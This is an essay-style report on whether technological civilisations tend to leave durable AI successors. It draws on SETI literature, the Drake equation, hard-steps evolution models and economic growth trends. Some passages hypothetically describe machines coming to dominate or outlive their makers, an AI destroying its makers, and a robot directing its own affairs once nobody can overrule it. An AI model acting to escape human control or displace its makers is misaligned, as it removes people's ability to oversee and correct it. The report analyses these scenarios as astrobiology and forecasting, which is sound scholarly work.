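# Do technological civilisations tend to produce durable artificial intelligence successors?

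## What the question asks

A technological species may one day build machines that think, run themselves and repair themselves. If this artificial intelligence (AI) replaced or outlived its makers, it would be the longest-lasting thing they ever produced. Astronomers searching for extraterrestrial intelligence have discussed the possibility since the 1960s because it affects what they should look for and where. Roboticists have discussed it as a forecast about humanity. Both groups need to know what share of the civilisations that reach roughly the technology of present-day Earth leave behind an AI that lasts.

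The only evidence comes from Earth, which has produced one technological civilisation. That civilisation has used radio for a little over a century, and people still build, power and repair its AI systems. Nobody has observed a succession, so any answer relies on extrapolation from trends on one planet or assumptions about planets nobody has seen.

### The idea from Butler to Dick

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer who had recently read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler described machinery as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever, in which usefulness to people played the role of natural selection. He wrote that machines were improving far faster than anything alive and that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", and he urged his readers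 to destroy every machine. It is hard to judge how serious he was. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early thinking about self-reproducing machines, commentators still disagree over whether he wanted to support Darwin's theory or criticise it. In 1879 the novelist George Eliot had a narrator foresee machines capable of "self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction" that would displace humanity without being conscious. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which premiered in 1921 and spread the word "robot", extended the idea to human extinction. In *Robot at 100* (2021), the astronomer Milan Ćirković calls the play a first glimpse of evolution beyond biology, though Butler and Eliot had described such evolution decades earlier.

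Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway brought the idea into the scientific discussion of extraterrestrial life with *Intelligence in the Universe* (1966). The historian of astronomy Steven Dick, in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), quotes their warning that any society that sets out to build very clever machines must accept being "completely dominated and controlled" by them. The only prevention they saw was to keep the machines much less intelligent than their makers, and to destroy them or wipe their memories at regular intervals. The astronomers Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan published *Intelligent Life in the Universe* in the same year. The physicist Herbert Malamud reviewed both books for *Physics Today* in *Is anybody out there?* He found them more alike than different, and noted that both estimated how common thinking beings might be, "both biological and automatic". In Dick's account,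 Shklovskii and Sagan's book nonetheless eclipsed the other, and for forty years SETI kept looking for biological beings with radio transmitters.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed how machines could succeed humans. He argued that people already inherit a great deal that their genes do not carry, through libraries and computers, and that machines do more each year to maintain and extend that inheritance. Once machines can "handle their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help", culture no longer needs human bodies. Moravec was writing about Earth, and Dick extended the argument to the universe. Dick's premises were that extraterrestrial civilisations could be billions of years old, that technological civilisations last at least a century and probably much longer, and that cultural change is faster than biological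 change. He also proposed that a society able to raise its intelligence will do so, which he called the Intelligence Principle. He concluded that a civilisation that survives a thousand years after computers arrive is almost certainly no longer biological. He acknowledged that nobody has a robust theory of cultural evolution, so the argument rests on extrapolating current trends, and those trends come from one planet.

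### Civilisation, successor, durable

A technological civilisation is a society with industry, science and the means to make itself detectable across interstellar distances. Earth has been one roughly since the invention of radio. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) recommends dropping the term "extraterrestrial civilisation", because people have only a human idea of what counts as a civilisation, and prefers to speak of the technology that a telescope might pick up. Olev Vinn defines civilisation by function, as a set of technologies that help intelligent entities to exist, think and explore, and suggests that a sufficiently advanced intellect might stop needing one. The definition used here relies less on a human idea of civilisation, because it assumes nothing about cities, states or customs. It excludes intelligent species that never build anything, which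 does not matter here because they will not build an AI either.

An AI successor is an artificial intelligence, or a society of them, that directs its own affairs and can continue without the species that made it. A system can meet either condition without meeting the other. A successor may exist alongside its makers for a very long time, as long as it could survive their disappearance. "Durable" means lasting far longer than the makers' technological phase, and this report uses a million years as the working figure. That is about ten thousand times the age of radio on Earth, and the same order of magnitude as the lifespan of a mammal species, which Ćirković puts at a couple of million years.

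"Postbiological" is a looser word for any civilisation whose leading intelligences are no longer biological organisms, however that came about. Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, use the term for intelligences that run on engineered, non-biological hardware, and add that astrobiologists and computer scientists still argue over its exact meaning.

A machine can reason as well as a person and still be a tool rather than a successor. Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993) sketches four generations of general-purpose robots. The fourth reasons about as well as a person, but it still takes its purposes from people and works out how to fulfil them, even when they are as broad as "earn a living" or "make more robots". Such a robot remains a tool as long as people set those purposes and can change them. It would begin to direct its own affairs once nobody could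 overrule it. Getting its first aims from its makers would not disqualify it, since human beings did not choose their own drives either.

An enhanced organism is not a successor either, because the old species is still there. Two years after his first letter, Butler published another that instead treated machines as extra limbs, which made people "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship". Implants and edited genes would take that process further. Dick expects civilisations between a hundred and a thousand years old to go through such a stage, with human–machine hybrids. Children would still descend from parents, so even a greatly changed species would not yet have been replaced by something it built.

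### Cases at the edge

In Butler's letter, machines come to rule and keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, but they remain "entirely dependent upon man for even the continuance of their species". People feed them, mend them and assemble their young. Such machines direct their own affairs but fail the test of independence, because they would soon die out if humans did, so theirs is a takeover but not a succession. In his later novel *Erewhon*, Butler saw how the dependence might end. He pointed out that no single machine has to copy itself as long as machines collectively make machines. The test of independence therefore applies to the whole system, including its mines, power stations and factories, and the system fails if only people can run even one indispensable plant. Čapek's robots face this problem after the massacre, when, in Ćirković's account, they need the last surviving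 human character to help them reproduce.

Čapek also insisted that his robots were biological machines, made of something like flesh. They would still be artificial, whatever they were made of, because somebody designed and manufactured them.

Uploaded people are harder to classify. Dick reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects human beings to have their brains scanned and to live on as software. A society of such copies could last without depending on human bodies. Its members would carry the memories and attachments of the people they came from, which looks more like migration than replacement. Over a million years, though, they might change beyond recognition. Moravec held that any mind seeking immortality, whether it began as a human being or as an artefact, must "adapt constantly from the inside". The workable rule is to count an uploaded society as postbiological, and to count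 it as an AI successor only if minds of artificial design come to direct it. The drawback is that an astronomer looking from another star could not tell whether they had. Under this rule, an argument for postbiological civilisations, such as Dick's, is not automatically an argument for AI successors.

A dormant probe carrying an archive could easily outlast everything else its makers built. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that a civilisation devoted to computation might send "probes, archives, and seed systems" to nearby stars using few of its resources. An archive is not a successor, however long it lasts, because it has no affairs to direct. A seed system that could wake by itself, rebuild an industry and start new minds running would come closer. Tomislav Miletić (2015), in *Extraterrestrial artificial intelligences and humanity's cosmic future*,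 considers self-copying probes with a general artificial intelligence the likeliest means by which an advanced civilisation would first explore the Galaxy. They would travel to other stars and make contact with any inhabitants. Such probes would pass both tests if nobody at home commanded them.

Suppose, finally, that a species dies and its automated power grid, satellites and factories run for another fifty years, following old instructions until something breaks that the instructions do not cover. These machines would be relics rather than a durable successor, because nothing is directing them and fifty years is far too short. Better engineering could make them last longer, but they would still be relics. So would the beacons that *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) raises as a possibility, which would be built to transmit for millennia after their makers have moved on to other ways of communicating.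 The verdict would change if the machines could cope with problems nobody had foreseen. Elon University reproduces a passage in which Moravec imagines a company that goes bankrupt and abandons its robotic research station in space, which he says results in "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". If that wildlife lasted, it would be a durable successor even though nobody had intended to create one.

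### The Drake equation, the Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

The Drake equation, which takes its name from the radio astronomer Frank Drake, estimates how many detectable civilisations exist in the Galaxy at one time:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R is the yearly rate at which suitable stars form, fp is the fraction of them with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets in each system. The next three terms are the fraction of those planets on which life appears, the fraction of planets with life that produce intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent species that become technological. Multiplying these terms gives the number of new civilisations per year, and multiplying that by L, the average lifetime of a technological civilisation, gives their population, N. If one civilisation arises each year, N equals L. Dick notes that early SETI scientists commonly put L near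 a million years and that even some pessimists allowed ten thousand, while the only measured value is Earth's hundred years so far. A lasting successor could make L very large if it stayed detectable, but *Blink and you'll miss it* argues that a civilisation could last for aeons and use technology that present searches would recognise for only a small fraction of that time.

The Fermi paradox is the tension between the apparent opportunity for extraterrestrial civilisations to arise and the absence of any sign of them. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" at Los Alamos in 1950, but *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* credits David Viewing with first stating the paradox explicitly, in 1975. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler gave it its sharpest form. They argued that a civilisation with space travel could settle the Galaxy in a few million years, and that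 since none has reached us, no other civilisations exist. Others use the absence of signs to estimate a limit on how long civilisations last. In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) calculate that if intelligent life is common, technological civilisations last at most about 5,000 years under their most optimistic assumptions about life. They stress that this is an upper bound, not a prediction. The limit is hard to reconcile with a Galaxy full of successors that last a million years, unless those successors are hard to notice. This report therefore distinguishes visible expansion from quiet successors. Visible expansion is spread across space on a scale that present astronomy could detect or that would have reached Earth, and a quiet successor is a durable AI successor that does not expand visibly.

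The economist Robin Hanson coined the term Great Filter for whatever makes it extremely unlikely that any given piece of dead matter leads to lasting life that expands into space. Part of the filter may consist of hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions, possibly including the origin of life, that take longer on average than a planet stays habitable, so most planets never complete them. Part may also lie between a civilisation like Earth's and expansion into space, in which case humanity has not yet faced it. Succession overlaps only partly with the filter, because an AI could succeed its makers and spend a million years around its home star without expanding into space.

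### Three claims that writers run together

The question is about what technological civilisations tend to do. This differs from the claim that most civilisations existing now are artificial, which describes a population at one moment, and from the claim that human civilisation will produce a successor, which is a forecast about one case. Writers often move between these claims within a paragraph. The SETI Institute writes on its meetings site that "We are engineering our successors", supposes that something similar happens to other technological societies, and draws consequences for SETI. Time's *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's* moves from a silicon species arising on Earth to the state of life on planets billions of years older. An article in Smithsonian Magazine moves from SETI astronomer Seth Shostak's argument that machines evolve much faster than organisms to the claim that most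 advanced civilisations would be machine-based.

The claim about population can be true even if the claim about tendency is false, because successors may last much longer than their makers. Population should be measured in civilisation-years, the number of civilisations of a kind multiplied by how long each lasts. Suppose a thousand civilisations each have a biological phase of 1,000 years, and only ten of them leave a successor, each of which lasts a million years. The biological phases add up to one million civilisation-years and the successors to ten million. If civilisations have been arising at a steady rate for long enough, about ten in every eleven that exist at any moment are artificial, although 99 per cent of civilisations never produce a successor.

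If a civilisation has probability q of producing a durable successor, its biological phase lasts B years and the successor lasts T years, the artificial share of the population is qT / (B + qT). Dick's figure of one biological civilisation in a million takes B as a thousand years, T as a billion and q as, in effect, 1. If q were one in a thousand, the biological share would rise only to about one in a thousand, so artificial successors could predominate even if few civilisations produced them. Conversely, if nearly all civilisations were as young as Earth's, every one of them might be on its way to producing a successor even though no successors yet existed.

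The forecast about humanity is also a separate question. Factories, laboratories and investment on Earth are direct evidence about what humans will do. They are evidence about other species only to the extent that those species resemble humans, and *Xenology*, an early treatise on extraterrestrial life, lists reasons why they might not: cultural taboos, mineral shortages, biological obstacles, or being so long-lived and adaptable that they have no use for machines. A low average across civilisations would not settle the human case either, because humanity already has computers and so has got past whatever stops other species from building them.

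### The chain

The succession probability, q, is the chance that a given technological civilisation produces a durable AI successor. It breaks into four factors:

q = d × s × b × l

- d is the probability that continued development would reach an AI able to sustain itself.
- s is the probability that the civilisation survives that long.
- b is the probability that it builds such an AI and that the AI comes to direct its own affairs.
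- l is the probability that this AI lasts.

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. d concerns what technology would yield if work continued, whether or not it does, and s applies only to civilisations for which the goal is reachable. A nuclear war before any such AI exists lowers s, as does a catastrophe that people cause with weaker AI systems. A civilisation that could build a self-sustaining AI but declines to, or builds one and keeps it under control permanently, counts against b. An AI that destroys its makers and continues without them satisfies b, but if it breaks down a century later, it does not satisfy l.

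The conditions matter to the arithmetic because one trait can push two factors in opposite directions. Suppose half of all civilisations are cautious and half are reckless. The cautious have a 90 per cent chance of surviving long enough and a 10 per cent chance of then letting an AI direct itself; the reckless have the reverse. In each group 9 per cent do both, so the overall figure is also 9 per cent. Averaging each chance across all civilisations before multiplying would instead give 50 per cent times 50 per cent, or 25 per cent. The correct value of b, which applies only to the civilisations that survived, is 9 divided by 50, or 18 per cent.

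Multiplying the factors also lowers q more than people might expect. Four factors of 80 per cent give a q of 41 per cent, and four of 50 per cent give about 6 per cent. If the estimate for any one factor is one in a hundred, q can be no higher than that, however likely the other three are.

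## The argument from the timescales of evolution and industry

A common argument for machine successors compares speeds. Evolution needed about four billion years to produce a species that could build a radio, and that species built electronic computers less than fifty years later. Seth Shostak, of the SETI Institute, has long used this comparison to argue that any aliens astronomers detect will be machines. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio reason in much the same way. As a set of premises, the argument runs:

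1. Evolution takes billions of years to produce a technological species.
2. A species that has radio builds thinking machines within a few centuries.
3. Thinking machines then improve far faster than organisms do.
4. Therefore a technological species stays biological only briefly.

Estimates of the timescale vary. Gizmodo's *If We Ever Meet Aliens, They'll Probably Be Robots* quotes Shostak as saying that computers follow radio within fifty years, and AI probably follows fifty to a hundred years after that. In *ET machines sought by astronomer* he gives "at most only a few hundred years" between the technology for interstellar contact and AI. Rees and Livio, in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, suggest that machines may overtake humans in one or two more centuries and then persist for billions of years.

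Schneider calls the shortness of this interval the "short window observation". Motherboard's *The dominant life form in the cosmos is probably superintelligent robots* describes it as the idea that a society that learns to transmit radio signals is probably close to upgrading its own biology. This is a weaker claim than Shostak's, because an enhanced species is not a successor. Shostak also expects a stage of biological enhancement, but thinks it will be short. Wall's *Electronic E.T.* reports a talk in which Shostak compares this stage to putting an engine in a horse before deciding to drop the horse and build a car.

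The table gives the dates for Earth. The dates for life and *Homo sapiens* come from *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), and those for radio and the computer come from Shostak.

| Event on Earth | Approximate date | Time until the next event |
|---|---|---|
| First known life | 4.1 to 3.5 billion years ago | About 4 billion years |
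| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 years ago | About 200,000 years |
| Working steam engine | 1712 | About 190 years |
| Radio | 1900 | About 45 years |
| Electronic computer | 1945 | At least 81 years |
| AI that can sustain itself | Not yet | |

The time from the steam engine to the computer is about one 17-millionth of the time since life began. That contrast makes the argument persuasive, but the last and most important interval in the table has not ended.

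### Hard steps before technology

The four billion years come from a single planet, where evolution had to produce intelligent life before anyone could measure them. The physicist Brandon Carter worked out the implications in 1983. He noted that humans appeared about 5 billion years into the Sun's expected lifetime of 10 billion. Different processes determine the two timescales, mutation and selection for evolution and nuclear fusion for the Sun, so there is no obvious reason for them to agree within a factor of two.

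Carter considered three possibilities for how long intelligence normally takes to evolve. If it evolves much faster than stars age, humans should have found themselves on a much younger Earth. If it takes about as long as a star lasts, the match is an unexplained coincidence. If it takes far longer, most planets never produce it, and the few that do must do so before their star makes them uninhabitable, and will most likely do so late in the time available. Carter chose this last explanation, which implies that intelligent life is rare.

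On this view, evolution had to pass through one or more hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) uses dice to illustrate how the difficulty of a step depends on the time available. Throwing two sixes in a row is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen. On planets that complete all their hard steps in time, the steps fall at roughly even intervals, even if some are much harder than others.

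Suppose a planet stays habitable for 6 billion years and needs two hard steps in order, one with an average wait of 100 billion years and the other with an average wait of 10,000 billion. The chance of completing both is about 6² / (2 × 100 × 10,000), or one planet in 56,000. On the successful planets, the earlier step comes after 2 billion years on average and the later one after 4 billion. If the later step were ten times easier, about ten times as many planets would succeed, but these average dates would barely change. Both waits are so long compared with the 6 billion years that each step is about equally likely to happen at any point in that period, so its difficulty has almost no effect on when it happens on the successful planets.

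If there are n hard steps, the time left after the last one averages 1/(n + 1) of the whole window. The number of steps is therefore roughly the time used divided by the time left. Carter originally assumed that Earth had about 5 billion years left, which gives one hard step. Later climate models suggested that the brightening Sun will make Earth too hot in about 1 billion years. With 5 billion years used and 1 billion left, the estimate becomes five steps, spaced about a billion years apart. Carter accepts four to eight steps and slightly prefers six: the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sex, large animals and human intelligence. The fossil dates for these steps fit the model, with gaps of 0.6 to 1.3 billion years. But the model allows each date to vary by about as much as the average gap, so many other lists would fit too.

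The estimated number of hard steps also depends on how long Earth will stay habitable. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) cite forecasts of 1.0 to 1.9 billion more years. Given the 4.6 billion years already past, the shortest forecast implies four or five steps and the longest two or three. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) notes that the same mathematics has been used since 1953 to describe the onset of cancer. Researchers use it to infer how many rare mutations a tumour needs, and they can check the result against many patients, whereas Carter had data from only one planet.

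Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead fixed the number of transitions and estimated how long each would normally take. The candidate transitions were the origin of life, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction and language-using intelligence. The researchers first treated every order of magnitude for the waiting time as equally likely, from the time bacteria take to divide up to 10 billion billion years. After they added the dates from Earth, their models with three or four transitions gave about 99 per cent probability to transition rates so low that a planet like Earth would have less than a 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence.

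Part of that result comes from the starting assumption. The three-transition model put 73 per cent of the probability on such poor odds before any dates were included. The dates can rule out very fast transitions but cannot distinguish a slow one from an extremely slow one, so the answer depends heavily on the longest wait the model allows. The three-transition model would have to exclude average waits above about 40 billion years to put even 10 per cent of the probability on odds better than one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that limit unrealistically strict. They say the result would change if we found a second, independent origin of life or evidence that Earth will stay habitable much longer than expected.

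Mills and colleagues question whether a step that seems to have happened only once must be improbable. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out. They give the example of *Paulinella*, an amoeba whose ancestors acquired a photosynthetic bacterium roughly 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. Biologists know of three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species, against more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and vanished a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly have missed this second origin. A step may also happen only once because the first lineage to take it occupies the available niches, or changes the planet so much that nothing can repeat it.

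Mills and colleagues also offer an explanation for humanity's late arrival that does not depend on luck. Oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago, after 91 per cent of Earth's history had passed. Permanent human settlement needs more than half the present level, and open fires need about 88 per cent, so people could not have settled permanently or run furnaces much earlier. If rising oxygen determined when humans could appear, planets that started out like Earth might commonly reach the same stage. They do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they accept that the rise of oxygen could itself have been unlikely. They propose using telescopes to test whether oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on older Earth-like planets, as they should be if there are no hard steps.

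Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a model in which the last transitions could not begin until oxygen was high enough. More than 60 per cent of the probability still fell on rates that give intelligence less than one chance in a trillion of evolving. They kept the same broad starting assumption about waiting times, so this result does not settle the disagreement.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, propose two main obstacles instead of five or six: the genetic code and symbolic language. A code is useless without machinery to interpret it, and in both cases the code helps to specify that machinery, so code and machinery have to emerge together. They use game theory to argue that evolving systems easily stray from the narrow path to such a state, and they present the idea as a conjecture. The dates fit it poorly, but not poorly enough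 to reject it. The genetic code appeared in roughly the first sixth of Earth's habitable window, and language arrived with about a sixth left. If there were only two hard steps, they would lie that close to the two ends about 6 per cent of the time (2 × 1/6 × 1/6).

These disagreements are about how many technological civilisations exist, so they have little bearing on q, which applies only once a civilisation exists. The slowness of evolution matters to the timescale argument because, as Rees and Livio argue, evolution on different planets is very unlikely to be synchronised, and life around a star older than the Sun could have a head start of a billion years or more. An astronomer would therefore be unlikely to observe another civilisation within a few centuries of its first use of radio. This holds whether the delay came from luck or from oxygen, as long as the biological phase after radio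 is short.

### From radio to thinking machines

Radio and computers arrived close together on Earth, partly because the first electronic computers used vacuum tubes that radio engineers had developed. The rest of the second premise is a forecast. People have had radio for about 126 years without building an AI that can sustain itself, so if such an AI is feasible, the interval between the two on Earth is at least that long. No observation sets an upper limit on it.

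Economic history offers indirect support, because the growth of human societies has sped up greatly before. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found that three successive periods of steady growth describe them well. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under foraging and every 909 years under farming, which became dominant around 4900 BC. Under industry, it doubles every 6.3 years once the change from farming is complete. Growth therefore became about 250 times faster with the change to farming, and about 140 times faster again with the change to industry. Hanson also included an earlier trend, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, about 150 times slower than the growth of foraging economies.

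If another change sped up growth by one of these three factors, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought such a change could come within a century, and mentioned computers that replace most human labour as a possible cause.

The precision is misleading, because a second curve that fits the estimates almost as well puts the next doubling time anywhere from 18 days to four years. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave a range of one month to four years, and by December 2000 he wrote that the history "weakly suggests" a new mode. The data are also thin. Hanson had two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC, and he inferred early output from population. A modeller of the same history, commenting on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, doubted that elaborate mathematics gives more insight into such poor data than informal debate.

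Three economic modes give only two transitions, both in the history of one species. The third speed-up in Hanson's calculation starts from brain size, not economic output. The modes may not be separate, as Open Philanthropy describes the same history as growth that has tended to accelerate as the economy has become larger. Either way, Hanson's list contains only speed-ups that happened, so it can suggest how large another would be but not how likely it is. Hanson makes his forecast conditional on a faster mode being possible, and allows that the economy may be approaching fundamental limits.

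Foraging lasted about two million years. Foragers had tools, and by the end they had language and art, but their way of life changed slowly for most of that time. Another species might stay at an industrial level for just as long.

Recent growth has not followed Hanson's preferred curve. He dated the halfway point of the change to industry to 2020, when the curve implies that output should double about every 12 or 13 years and that growth should still be accelerating. By Open Philanthropy's figures, the last doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. *Hyperbolic growth* lists doubling times that shrank from 1,000 years in the first millennium to 15 years by 1975 and then lengthened to 20 or more. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-run trend, though it says radical increases are still possible.

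Faster growth would not by itself amount to succession. An economy that doubled every two weeks could still belong to people who owned the machines and could switch them off.

### Machines against organisms

The third premise has the most striking numerical support. Hanson reports that computer hardware had been doubling in performance every one to two years for decades, while the largest animal brains took 34 million years to double in size. But engineers and factories produced the hardware improvements, and the premise is about machines that improve themselves. Shostak expects each thinking machine to design a better one. In Nautilus' *It may not feel like anything to be an alien* (2020), Schneider calls the step from AI with human-like flexibility to AI that surpasses people in every respect "a short leap".

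Shostak says that within five years of a machine as capable as one person, its successor will be more intelligent than all humanity combined. If intelligence adds up across people, matching eight billion of them takes 33 doublings, so each doubling would have to take about eight weeks. At the rate Hanson gives for hardware, the same growth would take between 33 and 66 years. It could take longer, because a machine that designs better chips still needs factories to make them and power stations to run them. Hanson also observes that processes growing much faster than the economy almost always slow down once the size of the economy limits them.

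The argument should also compare machines with cultural change rather than with natural selection. Dick and Lupisella (2009), in *Cosmos and Culture*, point out that people have changed little biologically in 10,000 years while their culture has changed enormously. A biological species can also use machines to speed up its cultural change. Machines would then have to outpace a species that is using machines, and the comparison with natural selection does not show that they would.

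Even so, the premise can be wrong by a large factor without weakening the argument much, because a delay of sixty-six years instead of five is trivial if the successor then lasts a million years.

### What a later date would change

Shostak has a similar reply to doubts about the arrival of AI. After mentioning Kurzweil's forecast of 2045, he allowed that it might take until 2100, 2150 or 2250, and said, "It doesn't matter." He is right if AI is certain to arrive, because the biological phase, counted from 1900, would last between 145 and 350 years, which is negligible beside a million years.

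A delay matters more if a civilisation might collapse during it. At an assumed risk of 1 per cent a year, 23 per cent of civilisations would last 145 years after inventing radio, but only 3 per cent would last 350 years. At 0.1 per cent a year, the figures would be 86 and 70 per cent. An extra two centuries, though negligible compared with the length of the biological phase, can therefore greatly reduce how many civilisations reach the end of it.

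Shostak's reply also holds if growth slows, but not if it stops. An economy that doubles every 20 years still doubles about twelve times in 250 years, which makes it several thousand times larger. But Shostak assumes that someone will eventually build a self-sustaining AI, whether in 2250 or some other year. If growth stops first, because materials run out or research stops yielding results, no one ever builds it.

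The argument also does not address the possibility that Earth is untypical. Earth's step from radio to computers can be treated as a single trial. Suppose that, before looking at Earth, we consider every possible share of radio-using civilisations that build computers within fifty years equally likely. Earth's one success raises the expected share from a half to two-thirds, but leaves a 5 per cent chance that the true share is below 22 per cent. Earth has not yet provided even one success for the step from computers to a durable successor.

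Human existence also provides no indirect evidence that the step to an AI successor is easy. Humans were bound to find the steps in their own evolutionary past completed, however unlikely those steps were, because they could not have existed otherwise. Their existence does not require an AI successor, and they do not have one.

If Earth, as a single example, is too small a sample to show that successors are common, it is also too small to show that they are rare. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recount a similar dispute about intelligence. The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that intelligence must be improbable because only one species on Earth had evolved it. The astronomer Carl Sagan answered that if we can extrapolate from Earth, we should treat it as an average case, and if we can't, Mayr's argument fails as well.

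### Quick if it happens

Even if every successor arrived quickly, most civilisations might never have one. In a hypothetical group of a thousand civilisations with radio, ten might be succeeded by an AI within 200 years, while the other 990 never build one and remain biological for a million years. Shostak's timetable would be correct for those ten, but the succession rate would be 1 per cent and the average biological phase would last about 990,000 years.

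If the other 990 instead destroy themselves 200 years after inventing radio, the biological phase is brief everywhere, in line with the argument's conclusion, but the succession rate is still 1 per cent. A short biological phase is therefore compatible with almost any value of q.

In Wall's report, Shostak says that "any society that invents radio" will have invented its successors within a few centuries. The timescales are much better evidence for how soon successors would arrive than for the claim that every such society produces them. If Earth's pace is a guide, slowness is unlikely to explain why a civilisation has no successor after 10,000 years of growing science and industry. Either it cannot build such a machine or its people have chosen not to let one take over.

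## Whether artificial intelligence is a likely discovery

Whether continued work would ever produce a self-sustaining AI (the factor d) depends mostly on physics and on how hard it is to design a thinking machine, which are the same everywhere. Most species with comparable science can therefore probably build such a machine if humans can, and probably cannot otherwise. A d of 80 per cent would mainly reflect uncertainty about whether such an AI is possible at all, and only slightly the share of civilisations able to build it. Earth's experience is also better evidence about d than about how often other species destroy themselves or what they would choose to build.

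### The argument from evolution

Hans Moravec compared AI to heavier-than-air flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people built aeroplanes, and in his view brains show the same for AI. The philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and that if evolution could do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine both versions in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, where they define human-level AI as a system that at least matches people in virtually every domain of interest.

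This is a strong argument that self-sustaining artificial intelligence is possible. Human brains are physical objects made of common elements, and human populations dig their own ores, generate their own power and train their own replacements. Matter can therefore both reason and sustain an industry. Even if only something like living tissue could do these things, an engineered organism would still be artificial, as Čapek's robots were.

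One way to reach AI in practice might be to run evolution again inside a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate, erring on the high side, that the world's animals have about 10^25 neurons. They estimate that simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution in a one-year run would take between 10^31 and 10^44 calculations per second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote managed 10^16. Ordinary computers were then becoming ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years, and at that rate closing the gap would take between 100 and 190 years.

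Engineers could reduce the computation needed to evolve intelligence, because natural selection is an inefficient way to produce it. Natural selection also selects for other traits, such as resistance to parasites, and keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom say that the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing between these figures.

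The other approach leaves the method open. If an unguided process found intelligence, the problem cannot be extremely hard, and engineers will probably solve it somehow. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this assumes engineers are good at such problems, which requires evidence from outside evolution. Someone confident enough in engineers would not need the evolutionary argument.

Engineers built today's leading AI systems without repeating evolution. They trained artificial neural networks on huge collections of text and other human records, so the systems started from what people had already worked out. Other technological species would probably have similar records, since it is hard to see how science could accumulate without them.

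### A result that observers were bound to find

Both approaches assume that intelligence was not exceptionally hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom object that its appearance on Earth cannot show this. They describe two possible universes. In one, brains improve smoothly up to the human level on most planets with life. In the other, workable brain designs are so rare that only one living planet in 10^1000 ever produces human-level intelligence. Every civilisation in either universe will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. This is an observation selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to make the observation.

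Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms; if tails, a thousand. You know this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who exist. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1 per cent would be after tails, so you should put the probability of heads at 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. This makes tails a hundred times likelier than heads before you learn your room number. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then favours heads by the same factor, so heads and tails end up equally probable.

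Self-indication strongly favours the universe in which evolved intelligence is common, because it contains vastly more observers like us. If the two universes started out equally probable, that one becomes about 10^1000 times more likely than the other, and almost no biological evidence could reverse that. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from almost no observation. Self-sampling favours neither universe, because all evolved observers in both find that they evolved, so we need other evidence to decide between them.

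The best such evidence comes from animals outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, but octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows separated from the human line about 300 million years ago, and one captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated about 100 million years ago, also use tools. Human observers could have existed without any of these animals being clever, so the selection effect does not explain their intelligence.

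However, all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and nervous systems of that kind may have evolved only once, possibly by luck. Similarly, eyes developed separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. It may also be impossible to scale up an octopus brain to human level, just as a chess program that beats every human player is of little use for anything else. In slides on the same subject, Shulman leaves three possibilities open: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from a flatworm-like ancestor, the last stretch from crow or chimpanzee to human is a hard step, or the ancestor's brain happened to have an unusually extensible design.

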